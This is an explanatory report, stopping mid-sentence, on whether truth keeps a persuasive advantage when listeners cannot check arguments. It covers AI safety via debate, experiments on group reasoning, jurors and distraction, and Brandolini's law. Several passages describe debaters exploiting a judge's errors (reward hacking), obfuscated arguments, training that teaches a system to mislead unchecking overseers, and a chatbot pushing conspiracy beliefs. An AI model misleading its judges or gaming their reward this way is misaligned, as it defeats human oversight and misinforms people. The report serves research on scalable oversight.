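# Whether truth keeps a persuasive advantage when arguments exceed the listener's ability to check them

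## What would it mean for truth to have a persuasive advantage?

Truth has a persuasive advantage if, other things being equal, a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one. This idea has a long history in the study of rhetoric and in the defence of free speech. Since 2018 it has also been a working assumption in research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

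The idea that truth has a persuasive advantage sounds reasonable when listeners can check what they hear. It is much less obvious when the argument runs to hundreds of pages, uses mathematics the listener never learned, or rests on documents that only the speaker has read. In this report, a *speaker* argues for a conclusion, and a *judge* is the listener who must decide which conclusion is right. Either may be a human or an AI.

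### Aristotle, Plato, Milton and Mill

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* contains the classic statement of the optimistic view. He wrote that true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", and that when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who argued the better case badly are to blame. He wanted students to practise arguing both sides of a question, but he thought the true side was "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

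Aristotle gives exceptions in the same book. He says that nobody can instruct some audiences, however exact the speaker's knowledge, and that the usual audience for a public speech cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. His remedy is to keep arguments short and build them from things the hearers already accept. That works when such an argument can support the truth. But when the only good argument for a true conclusion is long and unfamiliar, his account predicts that hearers will lose track of it and not accept its premises.

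Plato had already put the opposite case in the *Gorgias*. The orator Gorgias boasts that he would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for the post of city physician. Socrates gets him to concede that he would be more persuasive only to listeners who are ignorant of medicine, and so cannot check what they are told. But Gorgias would win because he is the better speaker, and he says he has used the same skill to persuade patients to accept medicine or surgery when their own doctor could not. The story therefore does not show that falsehood persuades better than truth. A comparison of the two has to hold the speakers' skill fixed.

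In *Areopagitica*, his 1644 argument against the licensing of books, Milton wrote a line that defenders of free speech still quote: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" People tend to forget his concession, a page or so later, that truth at first looks less plausible than many errors to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom. So he is confident that truth will win if the contest goes on long enough and nobody is silenced, but he does not claim that it makes the better first impression.

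John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), was more doubtful. He called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, though he was writing there about force, not bad argument. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appears at a time when it can survive. That advantage can take centuries to have an effect, so it doesn't help a listener judge a single argument now. Mill estimated that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging for every one who can. He trusted discussion to correct mistakes, and he insisted that every side needs an advocate, because very few people can judge a question well after hearing only one side.

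### Why either side might have the easier job

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, give the plainest reason to expect truth to have a persuasive advantage: true claims come with more and better evidence than false ones, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

The other reason truth could have an advantage is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two speakers see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a certain thin rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. He cannot admit there is an eye in the rectangle, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the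 top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said so far, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. This difficulty depends on Bob being held to his earlier claims. In the paper's small test with images of handwritten digits, a dishonest program did noticeably better when it did not have to name its false digit in advance.

On the other hand, there is usually one true answer and many false ones, so a dishonest speaker can choose the falsehood most likely to convince a particular listener, while an honest speaker must defend the truth even when it sounds odd. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion matches what one already thinks. A liar can exploit this by opening with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that false claims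 are easier to argue for because the speaker isn't constrained by facts. In their experiments, a chatbot moved unsure people towards conspiracy theories about as far as it moved others away from them.

Which of these forces is stronger probably depends on the question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, contrast two debates. In one, about the solution to a system of equations, the judge can easily tell who won, and the most convincing answer is also the accurate one. In the other, about which of two immigration policies to choose, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

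A persuasive advantage for truth is an advantage in arguing for the true conclusion, whether or not the speaker believes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a liar must disbelieve what they say, whereas many speakers defend false answers sincerely. A speaker who believes the false answer might argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the true one. A shortage of good evidence hampers anyone defending a false answer, but only a liar also has the strain of knowingly inventing a story.

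### Putting a number on it

*Truth's advantage* is how much more persuasive the true side is than the false side when the speakers are equally skilled and the listener is the same. To measure it, experimenters need to know the correct answer to each question, called the *ground truth*, so they can score the listener's answers.

In a *debate*, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Truth's advantage is the true side's share of the verdicts minus 50 percentage points. If a judge hears 100 debates and picks the true side in 70, the advantage is +20. If the judge picks it in 50, the advantage is zero, and if in 45, it is −5, which is worse than chance. The debaters should swap sides between debates, so that one debater's greater skill isn't mistaken for an advantage of truth.

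In a *consultancy*, one speaker argues for a right or wrong answer with no opponent, so the natural measure is the change in the listener's belief. For example, listeners might rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, starting at 50. If a speaker moves them 12 points towards the true answer when arguing for it, and moves a similar group 9 points towards the false answer when arguing for that, truth's advantage is 12 − 9, or +3. A speaker who could move people 30 points in either direction would be very persuasive, but truth's advantage would be zero. Starting points also matter, since a listener who is already 95% sure of the truth can move only five points towards it.

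The share of verdicts the true side wins and the change in judges' confidence can't be converted into each other. If 100 judges each give the true answer a 49% chance and a debate moves each of them to 51%, the true side's share of verdicts rises from 0% to 100%, although each judge's confidence rose by only two percentage points.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a related quantity that covers both set-ups. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing a speaker argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing a speaker argue for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. This is positive, so a speaker does better by arguing for the true answer. But this judge still thinks the false answer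 is more likely than not after hearing only the case for it.

That example suggests that truth can have an advantage without listeners ending up better informed than before, and that the reverse can also happen. The following three invented sets of debates illustrate the distinction.

| Judges right before | Judges right after | Truth's advantage | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −5 | +15 |
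| 50% | 70% | +20 | +20 |
| 80% | 65% | +15 | −15 |

In the top row, the judges started with a misconception and debate helped, though the false side still won more often than not. In the bottom row, most judges already knew the right answer, and the debate persuaded some of them to switch to the wrong one. The +15 there reflects what they knew beforehand more than the debaters' arguments, so the share of verdicts for the truth means little without a record of what the judges believed at the start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of 16.3 points in accuracy and an advantage for truth of 7.6 points.

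Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an extreme hypothetical scheme, OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the system is right nine times in ten, so is the judge. But truth has no persuasive advantage, because the judge would have believed the opposite answer just as readily.

### Four ways to lose a listener

Sometimes a listener cannot check an argument because the evidence is hidden, as when a witness saw an accident that the jury did not. Debate cannot settle a question if the evidence needed to answer it is never shown. Irving and colleagues give the example of arguing over whether a coin came up heads when nobody ever shows the coin. Experiments with hidden evidence therefore let debaters reveal small pieces that they cannot fake, such as a single pixel of a photograph.

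An argument can also be too long for a listener to check, even if every step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long and a dispute over whether Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, contains the first mistake. They also describe a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In mathematics, a program called a *proof checker* can mechanically verify every step of a formally written proof, but arguments about medicine or policy are seldom written in a form that such a program could read.

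A short argument can also be too difficult if it uses concepts the judge does not have. The judge can sometimes still check the argument by its form. Someone who does not know what a "functor" is may still see that a statement about functors follows from three others that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

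Finally, an argument may contain too many claims for the judge to check in the time available. A hundred assertions may each be short, plain and checkable, but if each takes ten minutes to look up, a judge with an hour will get through only six. Kovařík and Carey include this limit in their mathematical model of debate by giving the judge the "patience" for a fixed number of pieces of evidence.

Hidden evidence produces an *information gap*, where the speakers can see evidence that the judge cannot. Length, difficulty and number produce an *ability gap*, where the judge sees everything but is less able than the speakers to work out what follows. The difference matters for reading the experiments, because success across an information gap is weak evidence of success across an ability gap. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested simulating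 a superior mind by giving the debaters private information. Many later researchers did the same. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps less once the judge can read the hidden passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters fetching evidence and not from judges getting better at checking. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no private evidence and instead had a strong model argue before non-experts and weaker models.

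### The 2018 conjecture

Developers train AI systems partly by asking people which answers they prefer and making answers of that kind more common. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer, even if they couldn't produce one. Someone who can't do a backflip, for example, can still tell when a robot has done one. But Irving and colleagues argue that for some tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for any person to find, even with an explanation attached. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks.

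They proposed having two equally capable systems debate in front of a human judge. Each system states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one system's gain is the other's loss. For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and does not need to consider everything about either place, because each debater has a motive to bring up whatever most damages the other's case.

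The scheme rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) rewords the claim to say that, with optimal debaters, lies are easier to refute than the truth. The rewording is an improvement because the ease of refuting lies would not help the judge if a clever opponent could make a true answer look refuted just as easily as a false one.

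For the conjecture to hold, the honest debater has to find the flaw in the false case, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. The first step can fail when the debater faces an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion with an error that cannot feasibly be located, even by an opponent who knows the conclusion is false. The second can fail through *judge exploitation*, which is winning by using the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when it arises in training. The debaters must also be well matched, since a much stronger liar may tell lies that the weaker opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would match them by having one system play both sides. Formal results for idealised players and judges give the conjecture some support.

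Overseers depend on the conjecture because training rewards whichever arguments win the judge's vote. If truth has an advantage, a system trained this way does best by finding the right answer and defending it. If truth is at a disadvantage on some class of questions, the same training teaches the system to mislead, and a judge who cannot check the answers will see no difference in the verdicts.

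## Do good arguments still beat bad ones when listeners cannot follow them?

When listeners can check an answer for themselves, good arguments beat bad ones by a wide margin. Psychologists have shown this mostly with small groups solving puzzles. In other experiments, they took away listeners' ability to check, for example by distracting them or making the material harder, and the margin shrank and sometimes vanished.

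### Answers a listener can verify

Social psychologists call an answer *demonstrable* if someone who has it can show the others that it is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions for this in 1986, in a paper on groups solving mathematics problems. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, give them as follows:

- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
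- The group has enough information to derive the answer within that system.
- At least one member knows the correct answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
- The other members can recognise a correct answer when someone presents it.

An information gap means the second condition isn't met, and an ability gap means the last isn't. When all four hold, as they usually do for algebra problems, a group tends to adopt the right answer even if only one member proposes it, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". For vocabulary questions, analogies and general knowledge, a second member usually has to back the right answer ("truth-supported wins"). This is probably because someone who doesn't know what a word means can't work it out from a colleague's explanation, so a second person's agreement is the best evidence available.

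The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a 7 with a vowel on its back would break the rule and a 4 cannot break it. David Moshman and Molly Geil, in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Of those who worked alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. Later experiments found smaller gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), for example, reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups.

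A group member with the correct answer might persuade the others with a better argument, or just by sounding more confident. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested these explanations against each other. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Each student then read another participant's printed argument, with no indication of how confident its author was. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

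A larger online experiment used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle from the start gave up their answer. People who were very confident in the wrong answer changed their minds about as often as people who were not.

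These figures overstate truth's advantage, because the two arguments went to different listeners. The people who read the argument for the wrong answer had already solved the puzzle, which made it easier for them to reject. In one follow-up experiment, which made a fairer comparison, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, so that "cannot be determined" became the correct answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched, although the same argument had persuaded 21 of 50 people when it was valid. The 26 were not unusually good reasoners, since "cannot be determined" is also the answer most people give to the original puzzle. They seem to have noticed that the argument no longer worked. Still, the bad argument was a good one applied to the wrong question,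 and a skilled speaker might have written something more convincing.

The pattern held in face-to-face discussion. Among students in Neuchâtel, 22% solved the Linda puzzle alone and 63% solved it after talking in groups of three to five. In all 11 counted groups where someone started with the right answer, that answer prevailed, including four where someone else was the most confident member. French ten-year-olds behaved similarly on two arithmetic problems, with the correct child's answer prevailing in 14 of 15 groups. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. The children with the right answer had understood why it was right, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

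Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found a larger role for confidence when they gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems. Pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where that member was right, and in 7 of the 12 where that member was wrong. Part of the explanation may be that some people guess the right answer on multiple-choice tests and so have no argument to offer. This is why Trouche and colleagues, in their later experiments, counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

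### Answers that are hard to check

Hard problems differ in how easy their solutions are to check. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, used this difference to isolate the effect of checking. They gave 296 people online one of two kinds of puzzle on a network of dots. In the first, a version of the travelling salesman problem, the solver has to find a loop that visits every dot exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed loop by tracing it. The second is a game called Geography, in which two players take turns moving to an unused dot and the player who gets stuck loses. The solver has to find the move that guarantees a win. Checking a proposed move means considering every reply the opponent could make, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game.

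The hard versions of the two puzzles were about equally difficult, and fewer than one person in five solved either. Amir and colleagues then showed people a correct solution and a wrong one. Among those who had failed to solve the loop puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution and only 6% accepted the wrong one. Among those who had failed at Geography, 36% accepted the correct move and 55% accepted the wrong one. So on Geography, where people couldn't check the solution, they did worse than if they had tossed a coin. Nobody argued for either solution. There was also only one hard puzzle of each kind, so the exact figures may depend heavily on which wrong move the researchers picked. But since the puzzles were about equally hard to solve, the contrast does suggest that a correct answer's appeal comes from being easy to check.

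A larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds the answer, but the majority still has to recognise it. Suppose a fraction *s* of the members can solve the problem and always judge proposals correctly, while the rest judge correctly with probability *v*. A randomly chosen member then judges correctly with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*. A very large group will choose correctly only if this is above one half, which means *v* > (0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*). If 20% of members can solve the problem, the others need to judge proposals correctly more than 37.5% of the time. In simulations using the experimental figures, groups working on the loop puzzle kept improving as they grew, while groups playing Geography did best with 12 members and got worse beyond that.

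When nobody can prove the answer to the rest of the group, as with a jury's verdict, the usual pattern is "majority wins". Levine and Smith list several reasons, none of which depends on the majority being right: a larger faction has more arguments and speaking time, it can make life unpleasant for dissenters, and people in a minority start to doubt themselves.

Truth can still help an answer prevail in a group, but in one experiment majority support mattered more. In 1938 Robert Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. Collins recounts in *Group deliberation* that when most members already knew the answer, the group got it right 79% of the time. Cass Sunstein reports in *Infotopia* (2006) that when most members were wrong, the group followed them 56% of the time. A majority was therefore 23 percentage points more likely to prevail if it was right, while a correct answer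 was 35 points more likely to prevail if the majority supported it (79% against 44%).

Groups also tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In a typical experiment, a group chooses between two job candidates. The facts as a whole favour candidate A, but every member knows the facts that favour B, while each fact that favours A is known to only one member. Levine and Smith report a lot of evidence that such groups talk mainly about what everybody already knows and choose B. A fact that several people can confirm seems more trustworthy than one that rests on a single person's word. The bias is weaker when the group believes the task has a demonstrably correct answer.

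Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues, in *Demonstrability, difficulty and persuasion*, divided 234 students in Britain into advisers and clients. An adviser saw two pictures and answered a question about them. The client knew the question but couldn't see the pictures. The two exchanged text messages for 90 seconds, and then the client bet up to 100 points on the adviser's answer. Advisers took a share of any winnings and lost nothing if the bet failed, which gave them a motive to oversell their answers. Some questions had answers that a person could in principle prove, such as which picture had more black in it, while others did not, such as which of two faces the users of a website had rated more attractive.

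Clients were easier to persuade when the answer was of a kind that could be proved, and harder when the adviser had found the problem difficult. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the second result to advisers showing their doubts. A client who responds to those doubts is using real information about whether the answer is right. Distrusting every answer of a kind that can't be proved is cruder, because it discounts good advice along with bad.

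### Distracted listeners and baffled jurors

If good arguments win because listeners think about them, distracting the listeners should reduce the arguments' advantage. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested this in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a recorded message while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. One message argued for a tuition cut with either strong or weak arguments. Under mild distraction, students agreed with the cut more when the arguments were strong and disagreed with it when they were weak. Under heavy distraction, the strength of the arguments made no difference, according to Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook summary of the experiment.

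Distraction closed the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. It made strong arguments less persuasive because listeners missed their merits, and weak arguments more persuasive because listeners didn't get round to objecting.

This result became one of the foundations of the *elaboration likelihood model*, which holds that people weigh arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's status. Some of the theory's other predictions have been harder to replicate. One is that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments than people who don't. A large replication project, Many Labs 3 (2016), did not find this effect, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) found it with revised materials. Members of the original replication team then repeated the revised version in nine places with 1,219 participants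 and found the effect again, but it was much smaller. So the general idea has support, but the size of the effect in any one classic experiment is not reliable.

Applying this work to truth's advantage requires caution for two reasons. First, researchers in this tradition usually choose "strong" and "weak" arguments by pretesting which ones attentive readers find convincing. The experiments therefore compare arguments that convince careful people with arguments that don't, and a false conclusion can have many convincing arguments. Second, distraction is temporary. In a later experiment, distraction no longer changed how much argument strength mattered when participants had more time to think about the message. Extra time would do much less for a listener who lacks the concepts needed to follow the argument.

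In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), mock jurors watched a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied whether the expert had strong or modest credentials and whether the testimony was simple or highly complex. Jurors who heard simple testimony relied mainly on its content, and credentials had little effect, but those who heard complex testimony found the expert with better credentials more persuasive.

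Cooper and colleagues had only 54 participants, about 13 for each of the four combinations, so their result needs support from other studies. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) provided some support when they found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved well-paid experts who testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. These jurors also judged the witness instead of the evidence, but the cue worked against the expert. Neither study shows that jurors did worse by using cues, since relying on credentials can be sensible when they cannot follow the content. To test that, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the science.

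In a later mock-trial experiment, participants heard two opposing experts, one of whom had stronger science. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in an expert's research made individual jurors more likely to side with the expert who had the stronger science, as the theory predicts. But in deliberations, groups were more likely to reach the scientifically correct verdict when the jurors who favoured it talked more about the experts' credentials. Talking about credentials helped these jurors persuade the others, even though they already had the better evidence on their side.

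However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. The problem is common in real courts because, as Hans points out in *Juries Judging Science*, trials now often include complex scientific evidence.

### Does technical material persuade by itself?

An argument's technical content might persuade people the way credentials do, by making the argument look like something an expert would write. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, tested this by asking people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine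 someone else's. The bad one was circular, since it only restated that people make mistakes about what others know. Some participants saw a version with an added remark about brain scans and frontal-lobe circuitry, which did nothing to explain the finding.

When the explanations contained no neuroscience, 81 people with no training in the field clearly preferred the good ones. When irrelevant neuroscience was added, they still preferred the good explanations, but their ratings of the bad ones rose from unsatisfying to about neutral, which narrowed the gap. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience were also swayed by the additions. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

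Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same basic result among 385 students in four experiments, with two differences. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, so it did not clearly favour the bad ones. It also raised ratings more than irrelevant material from other prestigious sciences did. If people were simply impressed by whatever they couldn't follow, physics or chemistry should have worked as well. A more likely explanation is that people think facts about the brain are the right kind of thing to explain behaviour.

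A related claim, that *pictures* of brains make an article more convincing, has little support. Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and reported in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) that an image made little or no difference. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments on neuroscience in text and pictures and found a small overall effect that varied widely between studies. The effect was larger on how satisfied people felt and how well they thought they had understood than on how convincing they found a claim or what verdict they gave as jurors. Neuroscience may make people enjoy an explanation more without making them much more willing to act on it.

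Kimmo Eriksson's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) is a purer test, because the added material had no meaning in its context. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research, one in anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. He added a sentence with an equation, taken from an unrelated paper, to one of the abstracts. Participants tended to rate whichever abstract had the equation higher. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, presumably because more of them could see that the equation made no sense there.

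Eriksson used only two abstracts, and he asked people to rate research, not to decide whether a claim was true. Outside the laboratory, mathematics can put readers off. Fawcett and Higginson (2012) examined papers in ecology and evolution and found that each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Readers can be impressed by a single equation in an abstract without working through it, but pages of equations take effort to read, and many biologists apparently don't make that effort. A speaker who wants to impress listeners with material they can't follow may do best to use only a little of it.

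### How far does skill at judging arguments reach?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have built the most developed case for trusting listeners. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments rather than for thinking alone. Speakers want to win others over and can wait for objections, so they produce lazy, one-sided arguments. Listeners evaluate arguments much more carefully, because they will be misled if they accept bad ones and miss useful information if they reject everything. This would explain why individuals do so badly on the selection task and groups do so well. Sperber and Mercier's *Reasoning as a social competence* opens with this contrast.

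Mercier and colleagues found direct evidence for the difference in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They had people write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then later showed them one of their own arguments as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer.

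This is good evidence that people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones on problems they are equipped to understand. Mercier himself accepts this limit, writing with Trouche and Sander that groups might do no better than individuals if nobody in a population has the concepts to understand a problem properly. They point to probability problems, which experts had argued about for years. Stanovich and West (1999) found that arguments for the standard answer to these problems were no more convincing than arguments against it.

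Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people who can't evaluate a message mostly fall back on what they already believe, which is why so much propaganda and advertising fails. If he is right, an argument that nobody can follow has little effect whether it is true or false, so truth loses its advantage but falsehood doesn't gain one. The clients who wouldn't bet on unprovable answers fit this account, but the jurors swayed by credentials and the readers impressed by a stray equation don't. Sperber described this exception in *The Guru Effect* (2010), where he observes that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In his account, readers first trust the author, then take the obscurity as confirmation that the author is deep.

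Refusing to change one's mind also fails to protect a listener whose existing beliefs favour the wrong answer. Levin and Druyan (1993) had schoolchildren discuss a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed, the rate at which something turns. The 13-year-olds had probably never encountered angular speed, and more of them gave the wrong answer after the discussion than before. Levin and Druyan thought that the more confident children had swayed the others. Trouche and colleagues suggest instead that the children who were wrong may have had the better arguments, given the physics they all knew. A child who gave the right answer could not have explained why it was right without a concept that none of the others had.

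## Is a false claim cheaper to make than to refute?

The listeners described so far mostly had one or two arguments to weigh. A speaker can also overwhelm listeners by making more claims than they have time to check. How well this works for a dishonest speaker depends on how much effort it takes to make a claim and how much it takes to refute one.

### Brandolini's law

Brandolini's law states that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini came to this conclusion in January 2013 after watching the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show. He had just been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, the remark became popular after somebody tweeted a photograph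 of a conference talk he gave in May 2014.

According to the law, a false claim takes about ten times as long to refute as to produce, so an opponent with the same amount of time as the speaker can answer only about one false claim in ten. Producing the claim is quicker because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can skip the research, while the opponent has to find out what is true, gather evidence and explain it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct it. But if somebody publishes a refutation, everyone who meets the same claim later can reuse it.

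True claims, like false ones, usually take less effort to state than to check. Saying that a bridge was last inspected in 2019 takes three seconds, and checking it takes perhaps an hour, whether or not it is true. Much of the asymmetry is therefore between asserting and checking, which burdens listeners but favours neither side. However, an honest speaker has to find out whether a claim is true before making it, and someone willing to make false claims can skip that work.

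### Has anyone measured the ratio?

Brandolini's factor of ten was an observation, but a few people have since measured particular cases. In *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law*, Husser (2025) needed more than 9,000 words to rebut about 80% of a 2,300-word article by the physician Vinay Prasad about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health policies, or roughly five words for every word answered. That ratio reflects one critic's decision about how thorough to be, and it leaves out the hours spent searching the medical literature.

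In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the costs in money. They had seven AI models write false or misleading news articles, then used an AI agent with web search to fact-check them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. In one case the article cost 1.38 US cents and the check 17.89 cents, a ratio of 13. Ratios above 100 came from the cheapest writing models, so the spread partly reflects what AI companies charge. The figures also don't show that a false article costs more to check than a true one.

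A refutation can be as short as the falsehood it corrects. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes experiments in which refutations of up to 140 characters reduced the effect of false tweets of the same length more than simple retractions did. But the researchers who wrote the refutations already knew the facts, and finding them is often most of the work of refuting a claim.

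Even a good refutation may not fully undo the effect of a false claim. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, reports that people who have seen a correction usually still believe the falsehood more than people who never encountered it. Returning listeners to their original beliefs can therefore take more work than refuting the claim.

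### Twenty claims in ten minutes

In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term *Gish gallop* for a tactic she associated with the creationist Duane Gish. The speaker makes so many weak or false claims, so quickly, that an opponent can't answer them all in the time allowed. Competitive debaters use a related tactic called *spreading*, talking very fast so that the other side will leave some arguments unanswered. It works because an unanswered argument gives judges an easy reason to award a win.

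Suppose a speaker makes 20 claims in ten minutes. The opponent also has ten minutes but needs two and a half to refute each claim, so answers only four. A judge who counts unanswered claims will score the debate 16 to 4 for the first speaker.

A judge who considers how reliable the speaker is will reach a different verdict. Suppose careful speakers get 5% of their claims wrong and careless ones 50%, and that errors are independent. The table gives the probability that 20 claims contain at least a given number of errors.

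| Errors among 20 claims | Careful speaker | Careless speaker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| At least 2 | 26% | over 99.9% | 3.8 |
| At least 3 | 7.5% | over 99.9% | 13 |
| At least 4 | 1.6% | 99.9% | 63 |

One error is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful speakers usually make one too. Four errors are about 63 times as likely from a careless speaker as from a careful one. A judge who first thought the speaker was equally likely to be careful or careless should now be about 98% sure that the speaker is careless. Even a judge who began 90% sure that the speaker was careful should now be about 87% sure that the speaker is careless.

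The result depends on how much longer it takes to refute a claim than to make one. At Brandolini's ratio of ten, the opponent has time to answer only two claims, and the evidence against the speaker falls to less than four to one.

The ratio also depends on who chose the four claims. The table applies when the opponent looked for the weakest ones. If the judge had picked four at random and all four had turned out to be false, the ratio would be 10,000 to one.

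After the four refutations, the judge should no longer take the other 16 claims on the speaker's word, but the refutations don't show that those claims are false. A careless speaker in this example makes about ten errors. The opponent has exposed four, so about six of the remaining 16 claims are false and ten are true. If any one of those ten is enough to establish the conclusion, the conclusion may still be right.

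The inference has two requirements. First, the judge must be able to tell whether the refutations succeed. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI and false positives in science, explains that the force of an observation depends on how often it would turn up if the hypothesis were false. If a fluent opponent could make four of a careful speaker's claims *look* refuted half the time, the ratio of 63 would fall to 2. A judge who can't tell a good refutation from a bad one therefore learns little from seeing four of them, and a dishonest opponent can use the method to discredit an honest speaker.

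Second, errors must be evidence about the speaker. If the subject is so difficult that careful and careless people both get 30% of their claims wrong, finding four errors doesn't help a listener tell them apart. Four errors also don't help if the speaker copied 20 claims from 20 unrelated sources, since a mistake in one source is little evidence about the others.

### When one counterexample is enough

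Sometimes refutation is the cheaper of the two. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin published a counterexample with only four:

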